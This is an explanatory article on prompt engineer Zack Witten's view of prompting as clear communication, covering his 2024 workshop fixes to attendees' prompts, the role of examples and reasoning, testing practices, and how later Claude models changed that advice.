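# Zack Witten's view of prompting as clear communication

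## Prompting as explaining a task to a capable person

Zack Witten is a prompt engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The prompt contains instructions and any material the model is to work on. Prompt engineering means writing, testing and revising prompts until the output is reliably good, and Witten has publicly argued that most of it is explaining the task well.

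At Anthropic, Zack Witten began by helping individual customers with their prompts, then moved to tools and teaching material that any customer could use, including a prompt generator. Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) describes how the user writes down what they want to achieve and Claude turns the description into a prompt template. A template is a prompt with gaps that a program fills with a new document or customer question each time, so an imprecise phrase in the template can spoil thousands of answers.

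Most of what Witten has said about prompting comes from two recordings from 2024. The first is a workshop, Neuwirth and Witten's *Building with Anthropic's Claude* (2024), held in June at the AI Engineer World's Fair. Jamie Neuwirth, who led Anthropic's startup team, gave a short introduction, and Witten spent the next hour and a half repairing prompts that the audience posted in a Slack channel. The second is a roundtable video that Anthropic released in September. In it, Witten talked for about an hour with three colleagues: Amanda Askell, who leads a team working on how Claude behaves; David Hershey, who helps business customers build on the models; and Alex Albert, head of developer relations. The four sometimes disagreed, so their views need to be attributed separately.

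### What the comparison claims

At the roundtable, Witten said that prompting is a matter of clear communication. The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting* quotes him as saying that "talking to a model is very similar to talking to a person", and that clear instructions and all the relevant information get the results. The quotation may be a paraphrase, since it is smoother than most people's speech. Jack (2025), in *The Popularity of New Chinese Interpretations Prompts Sparks Reflection*, summarises the remarks speaker by speaker and gives the same account of Witten's view, but adds that the writer also has to understand the model's "psychology". Witten was claiming that talking to a model is much like talking to a person, with some differences that the writer has to learn.

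The most useful part of the comparison is that the model, like a new colleague, has not sat in on the meetings and lacks the background. Fore (2025), in *3 AI prompts you can use to be more successful at work*, quotes Hershey on how hard it is for writers to identify what they know that Claude has never been told, and to write it down. Kennedy, in *27 Prompt Engineering Tips from Expert Prompt Engineers at Anthropic*, reports Hershey's simple remedy. When customers bring him a prompt, he asks them what they want the model to do, then tells them to write down their answer, because that is the prompt. Askell recognised the method from teaching. Students with a muddled paper could explain the argument to her clearly aloud, and when they wrote down what they had just said, the result was often a great essay. Presumably people supply background to a listener who plainly lacks it and forget to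 do so when writing.

Askell pictures the reader as a smart temp worker who has just arrived and doesn't know what the company does. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for business performance* uses an intern on their first day. In Anthropic's *Prompting 101*, a talk by two members of its Applied AI team, Claude mistook a car accident for a skiing accident. According to the transcript in Sozai's *You've Been Using Claude Wrong*, the speaker called the mistake innocent, since nothing in the prompt explained the situation. A temp given the same papers with no explanation might have done no better.

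In its documentation, again unsigned, Anthropic turned this idea into a test it called the golden rule of clear prompting. The prompt's writer shows it to a friend or colleague, asks them to carry out the instructions, and sees whether they produce the desired result. If they are confused, Claude probably will be too. The version that Fore found in 2025 specifies a colleague with "minimal context on the task", because a coworker who already knows the context would fill in gaps without noticing them. The colleague also has to do the task, because someone who only reads the prompt will notice instructions that make no sense but miss clear-seeming ones that two people would carry out differently.

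A model has to guess at any instructions the prompt leaves out. An example in Anthropic's documentation starts with a one-line request to remove all personally identifiable information from a text. The improved prompt lists what to remove (names, phone numbers, home and email addresses) and includes instructions to replace it with "XXX", copy the text word for word if it contains nothing of the kind, and output only the processed text. A careful human clerk would have wanted to know all of this. When a prompt is vague enough, the model makes up facts. In Anthropic's *Be clear and direct*, Claude invents product details in response to a bare request for a marketing email.

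The comparison also assumes a capable reader who can take the full explanation. Hershey advised against simplifying a task for the model, and The Decoder reports that the roundtable recommended giving it the relevant research paper where one exists. Askell said she writes for an educated layperson, someone clever who knows nothing about the topic, without talking down. But unneeded background hinders a model, as it does a person. While looking at a photograph of handwritten test-tube labels at the workshop, Witten said that extraneous information makes results worse, in text as much as in images, and that the writer should narrow the input to what the task needs.

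### The medication-review agent

The workshop's first case illustrates these points. An attendee named Gordie had written a template for an agent that talks to patients about a medication review. The template contained background information, a numbered list of rules and a slot for the patient's message. Witten ran it on three messages, which asked who the agent was, why the patient needed to do the appointment and whether the patient could schedule it for the next day instead.

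The first two answers were far too long. Gordie wanted no more than one sentence, since this was a conversation. The third answer apologised for having no information about scheduling, which also looked like a fault, because the service was open around the clock.

Witten first tidied the structure. He put labels around the background, the rules and the patient's message, fixed the numbering, and ran all three again. The answers were still long and still included the apology, because the new layout added no information about length or opening hours.

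He then looked for the prompt's instruction on length and found it in rule seven, which was to be concise and offer only relevant information. When asked why specifying a number of sentences should work better, he answered that "concise" means different things in different settings. It might mean a single word, or a page for a book review, and Claude has to guess which. Another attendee suggested that long prompts lead to long answers. Witten partly agreed, saying that a model may base the length of its reply on the length of the prompt when it has no better guide, but that a long prompt can still produce short replies.

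So he replaced the adjective with a number of sentences. He chose a range because he thought an exact count would constrain the model too much, though he said he was guessing. When he asked for two to four sentences, the answers were still too long. He changed it to one or two, never more than three, and the answers came back at two, two and three sentences. Someone had asked whether a model could vary the length of its answers with the question, as people do, and with this prompt it did.

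Three messages, each run once, are weak evidence, and the result missed Gordie's original limit of one sentence. But it does show that the fault lay in rule seven, which left the length open. Nothing suggests that Claude had ignored the rule. The fix also depended on the requirement being countable. Later in the session, Witten worked on a prompt for writing tweets that were engaging without being "cringe", which he couldn't specify with a number. He added the word "engaging" and said whose account the tweets were for. The new tweets had more questions and exclamation marks, and he concluded that he had gone about as far as he could without examples.

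The apology about scheduling, however, turned out to be correct. When Witten asked what the agent should say instead, Gordie first answered, "Sure, what time tomorrow?" Then he explained that he had left the opening hours out of the prompt on purpose, to see how the agent would handle a question it had no information on. It should say that it didn't know, which it had been doing all along. Witten had offered to add the opening hours, and for a live service that would have been the right fix. But without them, an agent that confidently offered an appointment would have been making up an answer that happened to be true. The conference's edited account of Neuwirth and Witten's session concludes that success has to be judged against the information the model actually receives. Anyone who manages people will recognize the mistake of blaming an employee for not knowing something that nobody told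 them.

### Layout and language

The labels in the medication prompt were XML tags, short names in angle brackets that mark where a passage begins and ends. An attendee asked Witten why he used XML when simpler notations exist. He said it worked a little better because Claude had seen a lot of XML in training. A few minutes later, another question came up about when to stop adding tags, and he said that XML "isn't even that important" and that what matters is separating the parts of the prompt clearly. He typed in a different kind of divider, which he thought would probably work fine, though he said he would not do it that way himself.

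Separating the parts of a prompt matters most when it contains somebody else's words. A developer can send Claude text in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, or in the user's message. Witten told the workshop he put almost everything in the user's message, because Claude seemed to follow instructions there a little better. An attendee had found the opposite, that Claude then mistook the developer's instructions for the user's own remarks. Witten had heard this from enough people to call himself "unusually likely to be wrong" about it. He suggested adding more labels to announce the user's message and mark where it starts and stops.

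He was firmer about the order of a prompt's parts. He said information should go above instructions, because instructions nearer the bottom "are more tightly followed", especially with long documents. He moved the article above the instructions in the tweet prompt and, at the end of the session, made the same change to a prompt for summaries. He told the audience to test this advice in particular, then added that they should test everything else he had said too.

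Witten said that short sentences and small words are better in most English writing, so they are probably better in a prompt. He made an exception for a long word that is exactly right, and he sometimes wrote in a more academic register when he wanted academic output. For work in another language, he would write the prompt in that language if he knew it well. A good English prompt is better than a poor one in a language the writer can hardly read. He thought the best option was to find a native speaker, explain the purpose, and let that person write the prompt. He gave the same answer when an attendee asked about languages that Claude knows less well. He offered no measurements for any of this, and the advice could well be wrong for a language with little training data.

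Witten corrects spelling and capitals in his prompts, partly because of a few cases of his own and some studies he remembered on typos, and partly because he is "pretty obsessive". Askell, by Kennedy's account, often leaves her typos in. Witten replied at the roundtable that careful rereading matters more than the punctuation itself, because someone who reads a prompt closely enough to catch the typos will catch other things too. Later practice at Anthropic favours Askell on whether typos need fixing. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces prompts that the company's researchers used to get Claude Mythos to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. The prompts are full of misspellings but very clear about the purpose, which was to find new attacks that beat the existing ones. Witten's comparison of prompting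 to explaining a task to a capable person suggests keeping that clarity even if the spelling is poor.

### The objection that a model is not a person

According to Jack's summary, Albert said at the roundtable that the model cannot stop the writer for clarification as a person would, so the writer has to foresee the confusion. Askell got around this by giving Claude the prompt and telling it to list whatever was unclear instead of doing the task. This gap between models and people has since narrowed. When Fore asked for an email to a boss without giving details, Claude replied that it would "benefit from knowing a bit more". That reply helps someone at a keyboard, but nobody is there to answer it when a template runs overnight on ten thousand documents.

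A deeper form of the objection is that a model may resemble a colleague only on the surface. A language model first learns to continue text, and a chat is also a text that it continues, so it is unclear why advice about colleagues should apply. In 2026 Anthropic proposed an answer called the "persona selection model". In this account, a model learning to predict human writing learns to produce the words of many sorts of character, and further training settles it on one of them, the Assistant. On one reading, the model is a kind of simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation, so explaining the situation in plain words is the right way to address it. On another reading, something quite unlike a person plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and the resemblance could fail without warning. Anthropic says it is unsure how complete the account is.

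The practical evidence so far supports Witten's view. The forum post *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* reports that strategies for dealing with people have repeatedly proved useful with models, though that is one observer's experience. Willison describes stronger evidence from Anthropic's own testing of Claude Fable 5.2. On small coding tasks, the model tended to build around existing code, even if that meant duplicating it, when the prompt presented the code as someone else's or left its ownership unstated. When the prompt described the code as the model's own, the model often merged the duplicates and sometimes fixed related problems unasked. Contractors and owners differ in much the same way, and a writer who thought of the model as a search box would not think to mention ownership.

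Even so, only some of Witten's advice rests on the comparison. Supplying missing facts, replacing "concise" with a number, keeping sentences short and having a native speaker write the prompt would all help a human reader, and he gave no other reason for short sentences. His preference for XML rests on a fact about Claude's training data. He usually left the system prompt nearly empty, but made an exception for prompts that let the model use software tools, because he thought Anthropic might have trained it on particular system prompts for that purpose. Neither the comparison nor a known fact about training supports his advice to put instructions last. A person may well prefer to read the question before the document, and Witten named no feature of training that would explain the effect. He and his colleagues had noticed it in the Claude models of the time, so a writer using a newer model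 has good reason to try both orders.

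## Examples and room to reason

Charlie, the attendee who brought the tweet prompt to the workshop, wanted five to ten posts from a long article, with no hashtags, no hyperbole and nothing cringe. He found the first batch adequate but not engaging. Words like "engaging" and "cringe" are hard to define, but people can usually recognise what they dislike. For example, "New feature alert" stood out on the screen as possibly cringe even without a definition of the word.

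Examples use that ability. An example in a prompt is a sample input paired with a good output. In his session with Neuwirth, Witten admitted that he had given examples "pretty short shrift" relative to their importance. He said that most of the effort and gains in writing a good prompt come from picking the right document and the right tweets to go with it, then altering the tweets to adjust the tone. He called this, in some ways, "more important than, like, everything else that I've said combined". He made an exception for JSON, a rigid data format, where other methods already worked well. But he typed only an outline of the improved tweet prompt, with gaps for the documents and tweets, and never ran it, so his ranking rests on his experience with other prompts.

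### Choosing the examples

In Witten's method, Claude writes a large batch of tweets about one document and the writer keeps the best. He mentioned cutting a hundred tweets to seven, numbers presented as an illustration in the edited account of his session with Neuwirth. The writer can also edit tweets that are almost good enough and add a few of their own. The writer then puts the document and the chosen tweets into the prompt as a pair. Claude uses the new prompt to write tweets about a second document, and the writer chooses again and adds another pair.

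Claude does most of the writing, and the person mostly chooses. The prompt has to include the full document because a tweet on its own shows a tone, but not which parts of an article are worth tweeting about. This makes the prompt long, and the user pays for all of it every time. Witten thought the cost was reasonable if the tweets had any economic value.

Having the model draft its own examples may have another advantage, which he didn't mention. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave school maths problems to three fairly small models. One of them, Mathstral, which its developer had trained for mathematical reasoning, got 83.8% right with only the problem. It got at most 74.2% with worked solutions from the dataset as examples, and up to 83.6% with its own correct solutions. Pushkin and colleagues think the dataset's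 solutions lowered its score by making it adapt to a different style. Neither kind of example helped, presumably because Mathstral's training had already covered what counts as a correct answer. Claude's training doesn't cover Charlie's taste in tweets, so somebody has to show it examples.

Witten also used bad examples, though he thought they rarely work on their own. He liked contrasting pairs, such as a cringe tweet and an excellent tweet about the same document. The pairing probably helps because a bad tweet by itself doesn't show the model which of its many features is the problem, and two tweets about the same document differ in fewer ways. He didn't think every prompt needed such pairs.

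When asked what to do if documents were too long to include several as examples, Witten said he would start with one extremely good example rather than shortened versions of more documents. He would then check the outputs, because Claude might fixate on details of that one document and carry them over to others. If the only example were about a product launch, a tweet about a research paper might sound like a launch too. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide, recommends varying the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, which is hard to do with only one.

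Claude's earlier replies can also act as examples. While repairing a prompt for role-playing characters, Witten added an instruction about how each reply should begin, then restarted the conversation because the old replies would have shown Claude ignoring it. Examples can be presented as earlier messages in a conversation or together in one block. Witten used one block because it was less work, and said he would love to know which was better. He had once compared them on a few datasets and found little difference, but he wasn't very confident in the result.

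### Examples and the newest models

The best evidence against Witten's ranking comes from his own company, Anthropic. Its programming agent, Claude Code, is a version of Claude that can change a user's files and run commands. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar about their decision to cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for the newest models. Shihipar said that models from around the time of Claude Opus 4 had needed a lot of examples. With the newer ones, removing examples was "extremely helpful", because the model was more creative than the examples it was given. Willison replied that giving examples was one of his top tips, and Shihipar said he had been surprised too. Wu added that older models still get the full prompt.

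OpenAI has reported something similar. Willison quotes its advice for GPT-5.6, which is to remove repeated instructions and examples and simplify tool descriptions. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%.

Neither company's result isolates the effect of examples. The Claude Code team also removed prohibitions, as well as rules that were right only about 90% of the time. Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the whole cut caused no measurable loss on coding evaluations. So the newest models can do without the deleted text, but it is unclear how much harm the examples did.

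Shihipar's examples also serve a different purpose from Charlie's. His article is about examples of how to use tools, which he says confine the model to "a certain exploration space". Claude Code's system prompt accompanies every request, from a quick fix to a whole new program, and a few examples cannot resemble them all. Charlie's prompt had one task, and he wanted to confine Claude to a certain kind of tweet.

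Some of what replaced the old prompt works much like an example. One new instruction is to write code that reads like the surrounding code, including how many comments it has, so the user's own files now serve as the example. Shihipar also recommends giving Claude reference material, and says that a working mock-up of a web page generally produces better results than a description of the design, which Witten would have agreed with.

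Even so, his ranking now looks too broad. He applied it to nearly every kind of prompt, but it no longer holds for a general-purpose agent running on the newest models. It may also be weaker for matters of taste. If a model could write a funnier tweet than any of the seven Charlie kept, those seven might hold it back, though coding evaluations can't show whether this happens.

Anthropic still recommends examples in its documentation, but in more measured terms than before. Its older guide, *multishot prompting*, called them a "secret weapon", recommended three to five, and said that more would improve performance, especially on complex tasks. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that the models pay close attention to examples, so the examples have to match the behaviour the writer wants. In the current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends "a few well-crafted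 examples" and still calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, which are what Charlie needed to steer.

### Reasoning before the answer

An attendee asked Witten how much he trusted a model's reasons for writing a tweet when he was choosing among its drafts. He said not very much, and least of all when the reasons came after the tweet. He said people are good at inventing reasons for what they have done and often don't know the real ones. He still recommended having the model think before it answered, and expected a better tweet whether or not the reasoning accurately described how the model arrived at it.

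He attributed the improvement to the extra computation. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it runs its whole network once to produce each one. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must reach it with very little computation. If it writes an analysis first, it gets another run for every token of the analysis and can build on what it has already written. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, supports this account and describes written reasoning as extending a model's computation beyond its layers. It also reports that the tasks that benefit take several steps, such as manipulating symbols.

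One problem from Pushkin and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water and spills one litre while adding it to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? Mathstral worked through the steps and correctly answered 15 litres. Llama, a general-purpose model, began by answering 16. It then reached 15 in its working, but continued into nonsense and reaffirmed 16. The researchers chose this problem to bring out the contrast, and Llama reasons well on some others.

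In his tweet example, Witten put a list of key points between the document and the tweets. He also told Claude to return key points first for each new document. He called this a lightweight chain of thought, a term for reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The writer can draft the key points or correct ones that Claude drafts. The example then shows Claude how to prepare as well as what to produce. However, the quality of the sample reasoning may matter less than one would expect. *Opening the Black Box* cites studies in which models answered correctly after seeing invalid reasoning, as long as the prompt had a coherent structure.

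The last prompt of the session was for summarising documents, and its owner wanted to stop Claude making things up. The best trick Witten knew was to have the model extract relevant quotes before writing the summary. Time ran out before the owner could supply a document to test this on. Anthropic still recommends the method for long documents, saying it helps Claude focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest.

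Preparation can also introduce errors. The attendee with the photograph of test-tube labels had asked Claude to go through the tubes one by one. Claude misread the first label and repeated the mistake on later tubes. Witten agreed that a model will probably stick with an early mistake, because it is "trying really hard to be self-consistent". His main tip for images was to have the model start by describing everything it sees, but a mistake in that description could spread in the same way. A person can at least check quotes and key points against the document.

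### The translation grader

Both examples and reasoning came up in work on a prompt for grading translations. An attendee wanted Claude to score a terrible Japanese translation of an English text on a scale of one to five. The prompt already asked for analysis before the score, but Claude gave the translation a three when the attendee thought it deserved a one. The attendee said Claude would notice errors but was very bad at turning them into a score.

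Witten suspected that the subject of the text was affecting the grade. Models tend to judge a text about something pleasant as good in every respect, he said, so he added a line telling Claude to judge the quality of the translation separately from its subject. He also wanted the prompt to say that five was the best score. His main advice was to include at least one example for each grade, with an explanation of why the translation deserved it, and to put the explanation before the grade. The examples would show Claude how bad a translation has to be to get a one. He thought they would help more than almost anything else, but he couldn't write them on the spot because he doesn't speak Japanese.

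Another attendee suggested skipping the analysis, asking for the grade alone and reading the probabilities. Before a model writes a grade, it gives each possible token a probability, so a program with access to those numbers can tell whether a three was nearly a two. Witten thought skipping the analysis would lose more than it gained, because the model does much of its thinking there. He would have liked both the analysis and the probabilities. The program could stop the model after the analysis, send the analysis back as the opening of the model's reply, and read the probabilities of the grade that came next. He didn't know of a model that allowed all of this.

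Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested all of these options. They used pairs of texts for which people had already picked the better one. The model scored each text separately from one to nine, and was right if it gave the better text the higher score. A tie counted as half right. These are the results for GPT-4o on the larger of two datasets:

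| | Single most likely grade | Average of grades, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning first | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| No reasoning | 84.0% | 88.0% |

Witten's preferred method scored 85.1%, and the attendee's scored 88.0%. Even the combination Witten wanted did slightly worse than probabilities alone. Wang and colleagues found that the grades bunched together after the model wrote its reasoning, and think this is because the model commits to one line of thought. That fits Witten's remark about wrong starts.

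Much of the attendee's advantage comes from breaking ties, though. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both texts the same grade in 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted averages picked the better text 72% of the time. That is enough to explain nearly all of the rise from 84.0% to 88.0%. Breaking ties would be less useful to someone who wants to know whether a translation is a one or a three. Reasoning also helped in most cases where the model compared the two texts directly. Still, Witten was probably wrong to expect so little from the probabilities. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) later found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole spread of grades usually works better than taking a single grade. They also found that no range of scores was consistently best, which is a reason not to treat Witten's suggestion of about five grades as a rule.

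His advice about examples has mixed support. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small models from the Qwen 3 family, which have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Seven examples raised it by 4.5 and took more than four times as much computation. On safety questions, however, the seven examples did better than reasoning, with 91.7% accuracy against 87.7%, and a written set of criteria reached 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgments depending on a specific policy. A model can't work out somebody else's policy by reasoning alone, and the same applies to the attendee's scale for bad Japanese.

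Reasoning doesn't fix bad grading of translations either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason before they answer, with worked examples in the prompt. The models still marked errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free, and they reasoned too long about easy cases. Training them on human-like grading steps cut their reasoning about 35-fold and brought their scores closer to human ones. Witten seems to have been right that a grader needs to see how a person gets from errors to a grade, but a handful of examples in a prompt may be too few to teach it.

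### Models that reason without being asked

In 2024, a writer who wanted reasoning usually had to ask for it. Many models now reason without being asked, so the request has lost most of its value. When Pushkin and colleagues started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", Llama's score on the maths problems rose from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral's rose only from 83.8% to 86.1% and Qwen2.5's from 88.6% to 90.9%, because both were already writing out good solutions. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may gain even less. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that, among judges from the Qwen 3 family, larger models judge better than smaller ones without reasoning, which leaves less room for reasoning to improve their judgments.

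The newest Claude models think in a separate block before they reply. On several of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the user can't turn this off. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought when told to answer directly if its effort setting, which controls how much work the model does, was medium or higher. Asking for written reasoning is now a fallback for when thinking is off, and some models may decline such a request.

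Anthropic also advises against prescribing the steps, because a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a handwritten plan. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives some reason for caution about explicit steps as well. It describes a test in which nine models had to plan experiments to tell competing explanations apart. Four-step reasoning instructions raised the score for predictive reasoning in all nine, but the changes in the quality of the experiments were smaller and mixed.

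Witten's key points have remained more useful than the general request to reason. According to Anthropic, worked examples still shape how Claude thinks about similar problems, and each should include a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. An article, its key points and the finished tweets follow nearly the same pattern. However long Claude thinks, it can learn what this particular writer considers worth mentioning only from the key points.

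## Testing prompts, and using code where code will do

By Kennedy's account, Witten said at the roundtable that the "engineering" in prompt engineering comes from trial and error, which separates it from merely writing prompts. Trial and error suits language models because the writer can restart the conversation. A person who misunderstood the first explanation still has it in mind during the second, but a model in a new conversation receives only the new prompt, unless the product it runs in keeps a memory. The writer can therefore try ten wordings without one attempt affecting the next. Hershey compared prompting to programming because the writer decides what data goes in, and too much of it slows the model down or overwhelms it.

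Witten said that people who don't read a model's outputs "might not even notice that it's making that mistake". He compared prompting to teaching, where a wrong answer is a clue to how the student understood the question, and the teacher adjusts the explanation. He also recommended reading prompts by other good prompt engineers.

### Baseline, change, rerun

For the workshop, Witten asked for prompt templates along with a few inputs that produced bad answers. Those inputs serve as test cases if the writer runs every version of the prompt on them. Witten had already started tidying the medication-review prompt when an attendee asked him to run it before and after his edits. He agreed and undid his edits to get a baseline. He then revised the prompt and reran it on all three inputs in the Console, Anthropic's website for developers.

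Ideally, a tester changes only one thing between runs. Witten's first revision changed the tags, the numbering and the line breaks together, so if the answers had improved, it would have been impossible to tell which edit was responsible. His later revisions changed only the rule on length, so it was easy to tell why the answers got shorter.

Witten usually set the temperature to zero when testing prompts. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero, two runs of the same prompt give much the same output. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out. A single run per test case is therefore weaker evidence on these models than it was in 2024, because a better answer may be due to chance.

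Witten had good reason to tell the audience to test everything he said. He had only noticed that exclamation marks changed the output, so his evidence on them was as thin as his evidence on typos and the layout of examples. An attendee asked about steering, which means altering a model's internal activity directly instead of writing instructions. Witten had found that it worked less well than prompting, but he had only played around with it and called himself a "diehard prompter".

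### The reviewer that was supposed to return only JSON

An attendee named Dan had built a chain of agents. One wrote unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works correctly. The next reviewed the tests and returned improved versions as JSON. The reviewer sometimes added a friendly sentence before the JSON, which will usually cause a program expecting only JSON to fail. Dan had tried to fix this by repeating the demand for JSON throughout the prompt, and he admitted that almost all of the prompt was workarounds for this one fault.

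Witten pasted some unit tests into the prompt and ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had just come out. Dan had done most of his own testing on the older Claude 3 models. Sonnet's reply started as JSON, as Dan wanted, but reached the maximum length before the JSON was complete. Witten raised the limit, switched to the faster Haiku model and deleted the lines demanding JSON, hoping to reproduce the fault. Claude then opened with a sentence announcing the JSON. That gave him something to fix, but it meant he never tested his fixes on the prompt that had been failing.

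His main fix was to prefill the reply. A developer using Claude's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, could write the opening words of the reply, and Claude would continue as if it had written them. Witten copied Claude's announcement into the prefill, and Claude went straight on to the JSON. He compared this to letting a child who keeps misbehaving do what they want, which can be easier than continuing to argue.

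He then added the JSON's opening bracket to the prefill. Because the data had already begun, Claude was very unlikely to write another announcement. Claude returns only the text after the prefill, so the developer's program has to put the bracket back before it reads the JSON.

Another method was to ask for the JSON inside tags. Without a prefill, Claude still wrote its announcement, but the program could extract the text between the tags with a short search pattern. Witten combined the methods by prefilling the announcement, the opening tag and the bracket. Claude completed the JSON, closed the tag and then added an unnecessary explanation, which the developer would have to pay for.

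Witten typed an instruction in capitals forbidding any explanation, but only as a parody of a frustrated prompt engineer. He recommended using a stop sequence instead, which is a string at which generation ends. If the closing tag is the stop sequence, Claude stops before it reaches the explanation. Witten could only describe this method, because the Console had no setting for it. The method also needs a small fix, because the API omits the stop sequence from the text it returns, so a search pattern that expects a closing tag will find nothing.

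Attendees suggested simpler versions. One asked what would happen if the prefill's words went at the end of the instructions instead. Witten didn't know, so he tried it, and Claude added an extra opening bracket. Another proposed ending the instructions with "JSON:", which worked. Witten said there were many ways to do it, but he considered his own the most reliable.

### Preferring code

Witten wanted people to learn from Dan's prompt that "falling back on code is better than relying on prompts". A few lines of code do the same thing every time, but a writer can't be sure how a model will respond to an instruction. He also suggested using a program to choose between the personas in a later prompt. When someone asked whether Claude could correct a prompt's capitals, he worried that it might change other words as well. He preferred to have Claude write code to do it, though he could imagine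 the code mishandling an ellipsis.

He also applied the rule to checking outputs. An attendee asked whether a model could grade how well replies followed formatting instructions. Witten said he wouldn't use one, because code can check a format, and he saw no reason to make a "pilgrimage to the oracle". For more "squishy" outputs, such as the medication agent's answers, he thought a model might work as the grader, or a person might have to grade them.

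The attendee objected that a model's judgment seemed necessary when a summary has chatty remarks before or after it. Witten suggested putting the summary in tags so that the program could extract it. The remarks would then no longer matter, and there might be nothing left to test. He did agree that a model could do the grading.

According to the edited account of Neuwirth and Witten's session, a reply can be valid JSON and still propose the wrong changes. In Dan's case, code could also run the new unit tests, but a test can run perfectly and check nothing useful, and somebody has to notice that. Witten thought model graders sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and the translation grader was a fair example. Anyone who uses one should first compare some of its grades with a person's.

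### Getting Claude to write the prompt

Witten often uses Claude when he writes prompts. He liked to work in a code editor with an AI assistant that could fill in closing tags, which are tedious to type when tags are nested. According to Kennedy, both he and Askell recommended getting a model's help with prompts, since the training data now includes the idea of prompting.

The prompt generator that Witten worked on does this for people who have no draft yet. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering*, an older guide with no named author, offered an experimental "metaprompt", a prompt that gets Claude to write another prompt, and suggested using it for a first draft or to produce many variations to test. In November 2025, Anthropic's overview page on prompt engineering sent people without a draft to the generator in the Console. The current version, *Prompt engineering overview*, instead sends them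 to a metaprompt recipe in Anthropic's collection of sample code.

Either tool can only work from what the user tells it, so the draft still has to go through testing.

### What replaced prefills

Witten's favourite fix for JSON, prefilling Claude's reply, no longer works on the newest models. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "powerful technique" and said a few sentences could vastly improve performance. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, and including Claude Fable 5.2, the API rejects any request that ends with a prefilled reply. Older models still accept prefills. Anthropic explains that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefills are unnecessary.

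Anthropic now recommends structured outputs for JSON. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the data's fields and their types, and the API constrains the reply to fit it. Newer models can often match a complicated schema when simply told to, especially if the program retries after a failure. To avoid an opening announcement, Anthropic suggests a direct instruction, tags or a tool call, with code to remove any announcement that still appears.

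So Dan's method has partly come back, although one clear request should now be enough where he used many. Witten's tags are still on the list. His preference for code has also held up well, since with structured outputs the API enforces a format that developers used to try to get through wording.

Structured outputs don't remove the need for checks. The model may refuse the request, or the reply may reach its maximum length before the data is complete, as happened in Witten's first run of Dan's prompt. The length problem can be worse on Fable 5.2, because the model's thinking counts towards the limit and can use it up before any text appears. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2. Anthropic tells them to validate the output in their own code, the same advice Witten would have given in 2024.

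### When three test cases are too few

A few hand-picked test cases can easily mislead. A prompt that fails on one input in twenty will get about five hundred of ten thousand documents wrong, but it will still pass three randomly chosen inputs about 86% of the time. It would take 59 inputs for its chance of passing them all to fall below 5%. Dan's reviewer failed only some of the time, so one clean run proved very little.

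The workshop's inputs weren't random either, because Witten had asked for ones that failed. Such inputs are useful for finding a fault, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is, and they can't show whether a fix has made previously good answers worse.

One attendee asked how Witten would test the JSON prompt at scale before using it in production, and he answered, "you need a bunch of test cases". The attendee said they had none. Witten thought about showing a Console feature that might help but wasn't sure it would work, and the conversation moved on to grading. He never said how many test cases were enough or where to get them.

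His colleagues also discussed which inputs to include. Hershey had seen customers test their prompts with careful, elaborate messages, although real users leave out details and type half a sentence. Askell gave the example of a prompt that grades charts from A to F, which also needs to handle someone uploading a picture of a goat. According to The Decoder, the team advises getting ordinary cases to work reliably before spending much time on strange ones.

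In its older guide, Anthropic called prompt engineering an "empirical science" and said that most of the time goes into building evaluations and testing against them. An evaluation is a set of test cases with a consistent way to grade the answers. The guide's procedure starts with defining success and collecting varied test cases, followed by writing a prompt. The guide also warns against revising a prompt until it works on a narrow set of inputs but does badly on others. A common precaution, which Witten didn't mention, is to set some test cases aside and run them only when the revisions are finished.

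Anthropic still expects people to have success criteria, a way to test against them and a first draft before they begin prompt engineering. At the workshop, people instead arrived with prompts and worked out their criteria as Witten asked what they thought of the answers. That led to confusion over what the medication agent should say about scheduling, which a written list of criteria might have prevented. But people often don't know what they want until they read something they don't like, so Witten's loop seems a good way to discover the criteria. A larger evaluation is then needed to find out how often the prompt meets them.

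In her talk *The prompting playbook*, Margot Vanlar, an applied AI engineer at Anthropic, first tidied an existing prompt, much as Witten did. She then identified particular failures and ran evaluations on each revision. The model had to pass a conversation to a human when necessary, but still give any information it could provide itself. A stricter rule about one could easily make the model worse at the other, so the test cases had to cover both.

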